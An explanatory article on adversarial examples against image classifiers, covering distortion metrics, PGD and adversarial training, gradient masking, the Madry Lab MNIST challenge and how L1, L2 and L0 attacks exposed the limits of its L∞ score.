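# How attack limits in robustness competitions can favour defences against one kind of attack

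## What a robustness score measures

Robustness competitions and leaderboards rank image classifiers, or attacks on them, by how often a classifier errs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier gets it wrong even though the correct label has not changed. For example, a neural network might label an altered handwritten 3 as an 8 when any reader would still see a 3. Without a limit, an attacker could paint an 8 over the 3, so organisers restrict how far an altered image may be from the original, usually under only one measure of distance. This limit makes scores comparable, but it also determines which attacks count. A defence can do well under one measure of distance yet fail against changes that are just as small under another.

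Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image, and for every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. On MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but it got every image wrong after adversarial changes less than a tenth as strong. Accuracy under random noise is therefore a poor guide to the worst case, which robustness scores are meant to measure.

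### Attacks and defences

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) adds the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any error or one particular wrong label. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. The budget, written ε, is the largest distortion the attacker may use.

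White-box attacks mostly work through the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss shows, pixel by pixel, whether brightening or darkening would raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a fast attack, now called the fast gradient sign method: move every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction, once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. With step size α, each one is

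x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L) ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and Π puts the image back inside the budget whenever a step has carried it out. Attackers usually start PGD from a random point near the original and may restart it many times, since a single run can get stuck.

The same procedure serves for defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on attacked images, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this adversarial training its standard form:

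minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, δ for the change to the image and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is an attack, which they approximated with PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. The objective doesn't include changes outside S, so any protection the network has against them is a by-product of this training.

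In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on another network and tries them on the target, so the attack needs no access to the target's gradients. In Szegedy and colleagues' first experiments, between 2% and 87% of the examples also fooled the second network, depending on the pair of networks. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box ones, but they are useful against gradient masking, which makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist nearby. For instance, a defence may round its inputs so coarsely that the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then fails because it has no gradient to follow, and the network looks robust.

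Gradient masking was once very common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on some form of it. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, each within the threat model chosen in the original paper. Signs of masking include a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, a black-box attack beating a white-box attack, random search finding errors that gradient-based attacks miss, and a larger perturbation budget failing to make attacks more successful.

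### Four measures of one change

The distortion metric is the measure of how far an altered input lies from the original. The four common ones belong to one family, the p-norms, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as

‖v‖ₚ = ( Σ |vᵢ|ᵖ )^(1/p),

where vᵢ is the change to pixel i. L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the root. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, and L0, which shares the name though the formula does not strictly cover it, counts the pixels that changed at all.

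An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose an attacker changes every pixel by 0.3, lightening the dark background and darkening the white strokes. The digit loses contrast but stays legible. Another attacker turns one black pixel white and changes nothing else. In a third case, a vertical stroke one pixel wide and twenty pixels tall shifts sideways by one pixel, so twenty pixels turn black and twenty turn white.

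| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Allowed under L∞ ≤ 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel shifts by 0.3 | 784 | 235.2 | 8.4 | 0.3 | Yes |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| A 20-pixel stroke slides by one pixel | 40 | 40 | 6.3 | 1 | No |

The L∞ limit of 0.3 allows the change that is largest in the other three measures but excludes the single speck and the sliding stroke. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes more generally that moving a picture by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in any p-norm.

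The images within L∞ distance 0.3 of an original form a cube in 784 dimensions. The centres of its faces lie 0.3 from the original, and its corners lie √784 × 0.3 = 8.4 away in L2. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) derives the 8.4 figure from the inequality between the two norms. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues put the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image of a different digit at less than 9. The cube therefore reaches about as far as a different digit in some directions, but only 0.3 in others. Resisting every change inside the cube guarantees resistance to L2 changes only up to size 0.3, so resistance to larger ones has to be tested separately.

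### From attacks to a number

Measured robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly under every attack tried within the budget. The true figure is the share that would be classified correctly under every allowed change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing this exactly is NP-hard for p-norm budgets even when the network has a single layer, which in practice puts it out of reach for large networks, so evaluators run attacks instead. An image on which every attack failed may still have an adversarial example that nobody found. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it.

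Mądry and colleagues' own results show how much the score depends on the attack. Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered test images correctly. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy fell to 95.6% under the one-step attack, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. It was 95.7% under the best transfer attack from a separately trained copy, so anyone who had tried only transfer would have reported a figure more than six points too high. Even long PGD runs can greatly overestimate robustness. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a different kind of attack that lowered the upper bound on accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained MNIST classifier by over 22 percentage points compared with a heavy PGD run. Stronger attacks take more computing time, however, and *Stop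 Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) treats the search for fast attacks that still give a tight bound as a problem in its own right.

Certificates are proofs that no adversarial example exists within some distance of a given input. They give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but the bound is often very loose unless the designers trained the network with the proof in mind. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their leaderboard for that reason.

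Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Some researchers attack every test image, while others attack only those the network originally classified correctly. The 89.3% above corresponds to a success rate of 10.7% if every image is counted, or 9.6% if only the originally correct ones are.

Both numbers depend on a chosen ε, but minimal adversarial distance, the smallest distortion that makes the classifier err on a given input, does not. Again, attacks can only bound it from above. If an attack finds an error at distance 2, the minimum is at most 2 but could still be 0.5. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses these distances to draw the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget ε for one metric. Its height at ε is the share of inputs whose minimal distance exceeds ε. A leaderboard figure is one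 point on one such curve. The curves of two models can cross, so their ranking may depend on which ε the organisers choose.

### Claim, rule and inference

Disputes over robustness scores often confuse three things. The first is the claim made about a defence, such as "89% of test images survive any L∞ change of up to 0.3". The second is the contest rule that determines which altered images the organisers accept and how they convert the outcomes into a rank. The third is the conclusion a reader draws, usually shortened to "this model is robust".

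Only an attack inside the stated set can refute the claim that a defence resists that set. If a defence is claimed to be safe up to an L2 distance of 1.5, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue, a demonstration with small L∞ changes is "important and useful research" but "not a break of the defense". The inference that the model is robust in general is much easier to refute, because someone who hears that a model is robust will not be thinking of a cube in 784 dimensions. Any small change that fools the network counts against that inference. A rule may therefore be a poor guide to robustness in general even when every claim scored under it is true.

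Athalye and colleagues found that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of two defences, among the nine they studied, that did not rely on masking, and their attacks did not invalidate its claim. In the same passage, Athalye and colleagues warn that training only on L∞ examples gives limited robustness under other metrics. The two findings are consistent because Mądry and colleagues had said that they were studying L∞ attacks and left fuller notions of perceptual similarity to future research.

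Researchers disagree about how much an L∞ or L2 result should count towards the broader inference, but on either side's view a bad score is more informative than a good one. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small p-norm changes necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues think it almost certain that a model which fails against p-norm attacks will also fail under more realistic threats, and they defend the narrow setting because its claims are precise enough to be proved wrong. Gilmer and colleagues are more critical, because they looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep altered inputs indistinguishable from the originals and could not find a compelling example.

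### Ranking attacks and ranking defences

Some contests hold the model fixed and rank the attacks. In the MNIST challenge that Mądry and colleagues opened in 2017, entrants attack one network and are ranked by how far they lower its accuracy. Other contests hold the attack procedure fixed and rank the defences. RobustBench, the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, runs the same four attacks on every submitted model and limits how much they can change each image. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the limit is 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2.

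In a competition between attacks, the distance limit determines which attacks can enter. An attack that needs to alter one pixel strongly is excluded from an L∞ contest with a limit of 0.3, however easily it would fool the network, so the published accuracy doesn't reflect it. When defences compete, entrants know from the limit which attacks to train against. RobustBench keeps separate leaderboards for L∞ and L2, and Croce and colleagues count it as a merit that the benchmark's threat models match those used to train the submitted models. They also repeat a criticism of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing defences under threat models they were not trained for. Matching the threat models is a fair way to check a defence's claims, but a model's rank on one leaderboard then reflects the kind of attack its designers prepared for and isn't enough to infer robustness to other kinds.

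### Three ways to relax a constraint

An experimenter who suspects that a limit flatters a defence can enlarge the budget, change the metric, or drop the limit altogether.

Raising the budget within the same metric tests the measurement as well as the model. An attacker with more room must succeed more often, so a score that does not fall points to a faulty attack or to masking. A larger budget can also reveal protection that ends at the limit used in training. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, for example, drops sharply just past 0.3. At an L∞ budget of 0.5 or more, no classifier can do better than guessing, because the attacker can turn any image uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at 0.7. A larger L∞ budget also cannot replace a test in a different metric. Allowing a single black pixel to turn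 white requires a budget of 1, which also lets the attacker repaint the entire picture.

Changing the metric tests whether protection carries over from one attack family to another, where a family means all attacks that share a metric or a type of change, such as L∞ noise or rotation. The new limit is hard to choose because a limit in one metric has no exact equivalent in another. For an L∞ limit of 0.3 on MNIST, the L2 counterpart could be anything from 0.3, which allows only changes that the L∞ limit already allowed, to 8.4, which is close to the distance between images of different digits. A defence may pass at one end of that range and fail at the other, so a result in a new metric means little until the experimenter has shown that the altered images keep their labels.

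With no limit on how far an attack can change an image, success rates are uninformative. Every working attack should reach 100%, since it can simply replace the image with one from another class. Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the mean or median distance between the original and altered images instead. The alternative is to replace the distance limit with a condition on content. In Gilmer and colleagues' scheme, the attacker may have to preserve what the image shows, only avoid suspicion, or include a payload such as an advertisement. They give the example of a pirate who streams a boxing match and crops the video to get past a copyright filter, which viewers don't mind. Tests of this sort come closest to what real attackers do, but a person has to look at the images to judge whether the correct label still applies, because a formula can't determine that.

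## The MNIST challenge and the experiment that dropped its pixel limit

In June 2017 the Madry Lab at MIT invited other researchers to attack its adversarially trained MNIST network. Few defences of the time had withstood attack, so this one was worth testing. As late as November 2018, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* described the lab's method as the only defence shown to be somewhat robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

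The MNIST challenge let attackers change each pixel by at most 0.3 (an L∞ limit). In October 2017 Yash Sharma and Pin-Yu Chen attacked the same network without that limit and fooled it on almost every image. Their result became the standard example of a contest rule that favours a defence, although it supports a narrower conclusion than readers might draw from the success rates.

### The contest and its limit

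*MNIST Challenge* (2017), the lab's repository page for the contest, gives the rules. The lab published its training code and the network's architecture (two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer) but kept the trained weights secret, so entrants had to rely on transfer attacks. It also published a hash of the model file, which would have revealed any later change to the network.

An entry consisted of altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.3 and had to stay between 0 and 1. The lab ran a script that checked these limits and then measured the secret network's accuracy on the altered images, which determined the attack's rank. The lab said it might also list novel kinds of attack that set no record, but they had to stay within the same limit. An entrant who fooled the network with changes of 0.05 ranked no higher than one who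 used the full 0.3, because the size of the changes did not count within the limit.

The lab started the leaderboard with standard attacks, the best of which left the network with 96.08% accuracy. Florian Tramèr lowered the figure to 94.36% the next day and to 93.54% on 5 July, the second time by running PGD against three adversarially trained copies of the network. The only later entry to do better was AdvGAN, which uses a neural network to generate the altered images and lowered accuracy to 92.76% in September.

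The lab closed the black-box contest on 15 October, released the weights four days later and opened a second leaderboard, for white-box attacks, in November. Its own PGD attack, with 100 steps and 50 restarts, reduced the model's accuracy to 89.62%. By August 2021 twelve more entries had lowered that to 88.00%, a difference of 162 images in 10,000. Attacks can't prove that the true figure is close to 88%, but such slow progress by attackers with full access to the model suggests that the lab's claim about L∞ changes of up to 0.3 was roughly right.

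Mądry and colleagues justified the choice of L∞ only briefly. They wanted the allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity between images, and noted that other researchers had recently studied the L∞ cube as a natural choice. They also tested the network outside the cube, using PGD with an L2 limit. It kept what they called "quite good accuracy" even at a distance of 4.5, where they thought the altered images could confuse a person. Readers in 2017 therefore had some reason to expect its protection to extend beyond L∞, but other researchers later found the network weak against direct L2 and L0 attacks.

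### The elastic-net attack

Sharma and Chen used an attack that they had recently developed with others. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, started from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and added an L1 penalty. EAD, short for elastic-net attack to deep neural networks, looks for the altered image x that solves

minimise c · f(x, t) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂², with every pixel of x between 0 and 1.

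Here x₀ is the original image and t is the wrong label the attacker wants. The term f measures how far the network is from giving that label:

f(x, t) = max( max over j ≠ t of Zⱼ(x) − Zₜ(x), −κ ).

Zⱼ(x) is the network's raw score for label j, before it converts the scores into probabilities. f is positive while any other label scores higher than the target. It falls as the target's score rises relative to the others, until the target leads by κ. Increasing the lead beyond κ doesn't lower f any further. For a non-targeted attack, which accepts any error, the formula instead compares the correct label's score with the highest score among the others.

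The number κ, which Chen and colleagues call the confidence, matters most in transfer attacks. With κ = 0, the attack can stop as soon as the first network makes an error. A second network's boundary between labels is in a slightly different place, so it may still classify that image correctly. A larger κ pushes the image further past the first network's boundary, which makes transfer more likely but also requires a larger change.

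The weight c balances fooling the network against keeping the change small. The attack tries nine values of c, with 1,000 iterations for each, and keeps the least distorted image that fooled the network.

The number β sets how heavily the attack penalises L1 distortion. With β = 0 the attack is Carlini and Wagner's. To see what a positive β does, suppose the attacker wants to add one unit of brightness in total. Putting it all on one pixel gives an L1 distortion of 1 and a squared L2 distortion of 1. Spreading it over 100 pixels, 0.01 each, leaves L1 at 1 but cuts squared L2 to 0.01. If the penalty is only on squared L2, the attacker therefore does best by changing many pixels slightly. L1 distortion is the same whichever pixels change, so under an L1 penalty the attacker does best by putting the change on the few pixels that affect the network most.

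EAD applies the L1 penalty through a separate correction after each gradient step. If a pixel differs from its original value by β or less, EAD restores that value. If it differs by more, EAD moves it back towards the original by β. The pixels that stay altered are those with a strong effect on the outcome.

Chen and colleagues found that, on an undefended MNIST network, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the mean L1 distortion from 22.6 to 13.6, while mean L2 rose from 1.95 to 2.40 and mean L∞ from 0.51 to 0.85. The attack succeeded on every image in both cases. An L∞ contest penalises this trade-off, because the attacker reduces the total change by altering individual pixels more strongly.

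### The attack without the limit

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, objected that the contest's rule weakened every attack not designed for L∞ and constrained the attacker unrealistically. They dropped the limit but kept the rest of the black-box setting. Using the lab's published architecture, they trained three networks on ordinary images. They computed adversarial examples against all three together, because they expected an image that fooled several networks to be more likely to fool another, and then tested these examples on the lab's network.

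They drew 1,000 images at random from the MNIST test set and compared EAD with Carlini and Wagner's attack and PGD, which they ran with and without a random starting point. For PGD they tried budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and reported the smallest one that gave the highest success rate. For EAD they tried three values of β and settled on 0.01, the largest, so a larger value might have done better.

The table gives their non-targeted results, with the largest distortions possible under the contest's rule in the last row. The distortions are means.

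| Attack | Setting | Success rate | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| PGD, no random start | ε = 0.9 | 99.8% | 199.4 | 10.7 | 0.90 |
| Carlini and Wagner | κ = 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| Carlini and Wagner | κ = 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| EAD | κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD | κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
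| EAD | κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |
| Contest maximum | ε = 0.3 | – | 235.2 | 8.4 | 0.30 |

At κ = 30, EAD made the network misclassify 94.5% of the images. In the contest, transfer attacks from an ordinarily trained network had caused errors on less than 4% of images, and the best black-box entry of any kind had caused errors on 7.24%.

Much of EAD's success came from using three source networks. When Sharma and Chen computed the examples on only one, the success rate at κ = 30 fell to 44.9%. Raising κ to 70 brought it back up to 94.7%, but also increased the mean L2 to 5.6.

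Targeted attacks, in which the network must give one particular wrong label, separated the methods more clearly. EAD reached 98.5% at κ = 50, against 92.9% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, 75.1% for PGD without a random start and 68.5% for PGD with one. Heavy noise easily causes an error, but it doesn't easily produce a chosen label on a network the attacker has never seen. At κ = 70 EAD's success rate fell to 67.2%, probably because the attack often failed to reach such a large margin even on the source networks. The successful targeted images at κ = 50 also had a large mean L2 distortion of 7.7, not far below the distance between images of different digits, so some of them may really have begun to look like the target digit.

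### How far the result counts against the network

The success rates alone are weak evidence. The highest in the table is for PGD, the attack the lab had trained against, and it was reached with perturbations well above 0.5, the size that is enough to reduce any classifier to guessing.

The case against the rule rests on the size of the distortions. At κ = 30, EAD's mean L2 distortion was half the contest maximum, and its mean L1 about a seventh. PGD at 0.8 exceeded the contest maximum in every column. The lab therefore accepted entries with much larger L1 or L2 changes than EAD typically made. EAD broke the rule only because it changed some pixels almost from black to white.

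Comparing EAD with the contest maximum somewhat favours EAD, because an entry reaches that maximum only if every pixel moves by the full 0.3. Real L∞ attacks usually stay below it, since a black pixel can't get any darker. When Chen and colleagues ran a one-step L∞ attack on an undefended MNIST network, the successful images had a mean L∞ distortion of 0.296, a mean L1 of 127 and a mean L2 of 6.1. EAD's figures at κ = 30 are lower than these too, so the conclusion still holds under the stricter comparison. They are also lower than the figures for moving a twenty-pixel stroke sideways by one pixel.

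The mean L1 and L2 distortions also give a rough estimate of how concentrated the changes were. For any single image, the number of changed pixels is at least (L1 / L2)². Treating the means as if they came from one image gives at least 67 changed pixels for EAD at κ = 30 and at least 416 for PGD. By this estimate, EAD's changes are sparser than PGD's, but still cover far more pixels than the single bright speck that would make the clearest case against an L∞ limit.

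The L1 penalty may not have been essential. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has no such penalty, still succeeded on 99.1% of images at κ = 50, with a mean L2 of 5.6, so an ordinary L2 attack would have been enough to show that the network could be fooled outside the cube. The penalty did make the attack more efficient. With β = 0.001 and κ = 30, EAD succeeded on 83.5% of images at a mean L2 of 3.69, while Carlini and Wagner's attack at the same κ succeeded on 71.3% at 3.70. EAD's mean L1 was also lower, at 43.2 against 51.0.

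Carlini and Wagner's loss function does not explain the difference by itself either. Mądry and colleagues had already run it with κ = 50, using PGD to keep every image inside the 0.3 limit. Accuracy under that attack was still 93.9%, even though the attack had full access to the network. When Sharma and Chen removed the limit, the same kind of loss caused errors on nearly every image, even though they had no access to the target's gradients.

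Sharma and Chen also claimed that their images had "minimal visual distortion", but the evidence is thin, consisting of example pictures that they judged themselves. For the non-targeted attack they chose pictures made at κ = 10, where EAD succeeded on only 39.9% of images and mean L2 was 2.6. These pictures don't show how the images behind the 94.5% figure looked. Those images had a mean L2 of 4.2, close to the 4.5 at which Mądry and colleagues thought a person might be confused. They may still have been easy to read, since a few bright specks can leave a digit legible, but Sharma and Chen didn't ask people to label them. Later researchers did ask human observers questions of this kind.

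The choice of PGD images also made EAD look better. Sharma and Chen compared PGD images at a budget of 0.8 with EAD images at κ = 10 because the two sets had the same mean L∞ distortion. This shows clearly that images with equal L∞ distortion can look very different, but it is not a fair comparison of the attacks, because someone choosing PGD's budget to keep the images legible would not pick 0.8. Sharma and Chen did, however, find visible noise in PGD images even at 0.3, where the attack transferred poorly.

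The mean distortions also cover only successful attacks. At κ = 10 they describe about 400 of the 1,000 images, presumably the easiest to attack, and leave out the 600 or so on which the attack failed. This selection matters much less where 94.5% of attacks succeeded, but even there a mean L2 of 4.2 doesn't guarantee that every image stayed below 8.4, and the paper doesn't report the spread. Nor are the means estimates of minimal adversarial distance, because EAD minimised the distortion needed to fool three other networks, and a direct attack on the lab's network might have needed less.

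Despite these doubts, the results at κ = 10 count against treating the contest score as a measure of general robustness. An attacker without the network's weights caused errors on about two fifths of the images, more than five times the rate of the best black-box contest entry. The mean L2 distortion was less than a third of the contest maximum. These results do not affect the lab's narrower claim about L∞ changes of up to 0.3.

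Sharma and Chen's title reflects this distinction. They first posted the paper as "Breaking the Madry Defense Model" but changed "Breaking" to "Attacking" within a day, and they presented it under the milder title at a 2018 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. "Breaking" would have been wrong by the standard that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues later set out.

### Training with a larger limit

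Sharma and Chen tested whether the lab could have countered the attack by training its network with a larger L∞ budget. They repeated the lab's training with budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. The network trained at 0.3 correctly classified 98.16% of unaltered images and 91.14% of images altered by PGD. At 0.4 both figures fell to 11.35%, and they stayed there at every larger budget except 0.7, where both were 10.28%.

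The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones and 1,028 sevens among its 10,000 images, so a network that always answers "one" scores exactly 11.35%, and a network that always answers "seven" scores 10.28%. Training had evidently collapsed to a constant answer. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same collapse when they trained very small networks against PGD.

Sharma and Chen concluded that 0.3 was the largest pixel limit at which the lab's network could be trained successfully, and they thought this understandable because larger changes are plainly visible. No network could have succeeded at 0.5 or above, so only the result at 0.4 is informative, and it may reflect the limitations of this network more than the difficulty of the task. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks could be trained more successfully against strong attacks, but Sharma and Chen tried only one architecture and one training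 procedure. Even a limit of 0.4 would not have covered EAD's images, in which the most altered pixel had typically changed by 0.8 or more.

### The same attack against MagNet

A second test of EAD used MagNet, a quite different kind of defence that Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen published in 2017. MagNet relies on autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Because they are trained on ordinary images, they tend to reconstruct unusual ones badly. A detector rejects any image with a large reconstruction error. If an image passes, a reformer gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original, which should remove small adversarial changes.

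Meng and Chen had tested MagNet against several attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, assuming the attacker doesn't know the defence exists. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) repeated this test with EAD. They computed non-targeted adversarial examples for an undefended classifier, then tried them on the same classifier with MagNet in front. An attack succeeded only if the image got past the detector and the classifier still mislabelled it after the reformer had processed it. They used 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset.

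On MNIST, the best version of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 10% of images and the best version of EAD on 90.2%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 52% and 79.8%. EAD did best at moderate values of κ, around 15 on MNIST. Lu and colleagues explain that the reformer can repair weak changes and the detector can catch strong ones, but neither works well on changes of intermediate strength. On MNIST, EAD benefited from this gap much more than Carlini and Wagner's attack did.

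Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen MagNet. On MNIST, they added two detectors that compared the classifier's output on an image with its output on the reconstruction. This kept the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack below 4% and cut EAD's best rate to 55.6%. Larger autoencoders, with 256 filters per layer instead of 3, also helped against the L2 attack, but EAD's best rate rose to 94.3%. With both changes, EAD's best rate was 66.3%. On CIFAR-10, larger autoencoders again helped against the L2 attack, but EAD's best rate rose from 79.8% to 93.7%. A designer who tested only with the L2 attack would have considered the larger autoencoders an improvement on both datasets.

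MagNet was not protected by an L∞ limit, so the case extends the argument from contest rules to the choice of test attacks. An evaluation can favour a defence simply because everyone who runs it uses attacks from the same few families. The case is also more relevant to MagNet's own claim than the MNIST experiment was to the Madry Lab's, because Lu and colleagues gave the attacker no more knowledge of the defence than Meng and Chen had assumed. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated MagNet, but their attacker knew that it used autoencoders.

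The size of the gap is less reliable. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and couldn't reproduce the strength that Meng and Chen had reported, so the original might have resisted EAD better. The distortions they print for EAD on MNIST can't be correct, because the L1 values are smaller than the L2 values, which is impossible. They therefore can't be used to check whether the two attacks made changes of similar size on MNIST. The values printed for CIFAR-10 are possible, and EAD's most successful images there had a lower mean L1 than Carlini and Wagner's (2.9 against 3.7) but more than six times the mean L2 (0.81 against 0.13). A strict L2 limit would have ruled out many of those images.

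## Direct attacks on the same model in other metrics

In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) used the Madry Lab's released weights to attack the challenge network directly under three metrics. This tested how little distortion a direct attack would need, which Sharma and Chen's transfer attack couldn't show. An L2 change of about 1.4 or less was enough to cause an error for half of the test images. Under L0, changing four pixels was enough for half of the images.

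### The best result for each image

An attack that works well on one image may fail on the next. Schott and colleagues therefore ran ten kinds of L2 attack, nine kinds of L∞ attack and two kinds of L0 attack on the challenge network. For each image and metric, they kept the smallest change that caused an error. An image that the network already got wrong counted as distance 0, and one on which every attack failed counted as infinitely far away. For each metric, they reported the median distance, which is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, and the accuracy at one fixed budget.

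Two of the attacks look only at the label the network gives, so gradient masking can't stop them. The Boundary Attack, which three of the four researchers had developed earlier, works backwards. It starts from an image that the network already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original:

1. Take a small random step that keeps the distance from the original about the same.
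2. Take a small step towards the original.
3. If the network still gets the image wrong, keep the new position. Otherwise go back and try another random step.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs and stops when it can bring the image no closer to the original. The final image is just on the wrong side of the boundary between two labels, at a small L2 distance from the original.

Schott and colleagues designed the Pointwise Attack to change as few pixels as possible. It first adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels fully black or white, until the network makes an error. It then goes through the changed pixels one at a time and restores each to its original value, unless that would correct the error. The attack repeats this pass until it can't restore any more pixels. For the L0 results, Schott and colleagues ran it ten times per image and kept the best outcome.

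The table gives their combined results, with the median distance first and the accuracy at the fixed budget second. Schott and colleagues built the defences in the last two rows.

| Model | L∞ (budget 0.3) | L2 (budget 1.5) | L0 (budget 12 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.08 / 0% | 1.1 / 8% | 9 / 19% |
| Network with rounded pixels | 0.34 / 64% | 0.9 / 3% | 11 / 38% |
| Challenge network | 0.34 / 88% | 1.4 / 35% | 4 / 0% |
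| Binary ABS | 0.44 / 77% | 1.3 / 39% | 36 / 82% |
| ABS | 0.23 / 8% | 2.3 / 80% | 22 / 78% |

Under L∞ attacks, the challenge network did about as well as its leaderboard suggested, with 88% accuracy at 0.3 against 0% for the ordinary network. Under L2 attacks, most of this advantage disappeared. Schott and colleagues write that the L2 changes needed to fool it were as small as for undefended networks. This slightly overstates the result, since the challenge network still classified 35% of images correctly at 1.5, against 8% for the ordinary network.

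Under L0, the defended network was weaker than the ordinary one. Fooling it took a median of 4 changed pixels, against 9, and changing 12 pixels was enough to fool it on every image. Even salt-and-pepper noise, with no attempt to remove unnecessary changes, needed a median of only 13.5 pixels, against 44 for the ordinary network. An L∞ limit of 0.3 rules out a single bright speck, and changing 4 pixels out of 784 is much closer to that case than the elastic-net images were.

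A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image, also had higher medians than the challenge network, at 1.5 under L2 and 10 under L0.

### Fitting to a metric and weak attacks

These results contradict the earlier report by Mądry and colleagues that the network kept good accuracy at an L2 distance of 4.5. The network's L∞ score was roughly correct, but it was a poor guide to L2 robustness because the network had been fitted to L∞. The L2 score was too high because the attack used to measure it was too weak.

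An evaluator can tell the two apart by keeping the metric fixed and changing the attack. At an L2 budget of 1.5, every gradient-based attack that Schott and colleagues tried left the challenge network with at least 88% accuracy. Some of these attacks estimated the gradient numerically instead of computing it directly from the network, and they did no better. The Boundary Attack cut accuracy to 37%, and even the Pointwise Attack, which doesn't try to minimise L2 distance, cut it to 71%.

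The choice of attack also changes the comparison with the ordinary network. Under the L2 version of PGD, the median distance was 4.8 for the challenge network and 1.1 for the ordinary one. Anyone using only that attack would have concluded that adversarial training made the network more than four times as robust. With all attacks combined, the medians were 1.4 and 1.1.

The success of a label-only attack where gradient-based ones failed points to gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues had inspected the network's weights and found a likely cause. Of the 32 filters in its first layer, only three did anything, and each of those applied a simple threshold to single pixels:

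output = max(0, αx − β),

where x is the pixel's brightness and α and β are constants learned in training. The output for a black pixel is zero, and it stays zero until the pixel becomes bright enough for αx to exceed β. Below that point the gradient is zero too, so PGD has no sign that turning the pixel white would make any difference.

Under an L∞ limit of 0.3, such a filter protects the model if the attacker can't brighten a black pixel enough to cross the threshold. Under L2, the attacker can push a few pixels well past it, but the gradient doesn't show which ones to choose. This explanation fits the results, although neither group tested it directly. It would also explain why Athalye and colleagues found no masking when they tested this defence under L∞, where the best gradient-based attacks came within about a point of all the attacks combined.

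### Rounding pixels to black or white

If the model's L∞ robustness comes largely from thresholds, a cruder defence, such as rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before the image reaches the network, should get a similar L∞ score. In an average MNIST image, more than 80% of the pixels are exactly black or white, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. A change of at most 0.3 can move a pixel across the midpoint only if the pixel started in that range. The attacker can therefore flip at most about 47 of the 784 pixels, and can't choose where they are.

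An ordinary network with this rounding step in front and no adversarial training misclassified at most 11.4% of images under a repeated fast gradient sign attack. The challenge network misclassified 10.7% under its designers' long PGD run. Rounding takes no account of what digits look like, so a high L∞ score on MNIST is weak evidence that a network has learned anything about their shapes.

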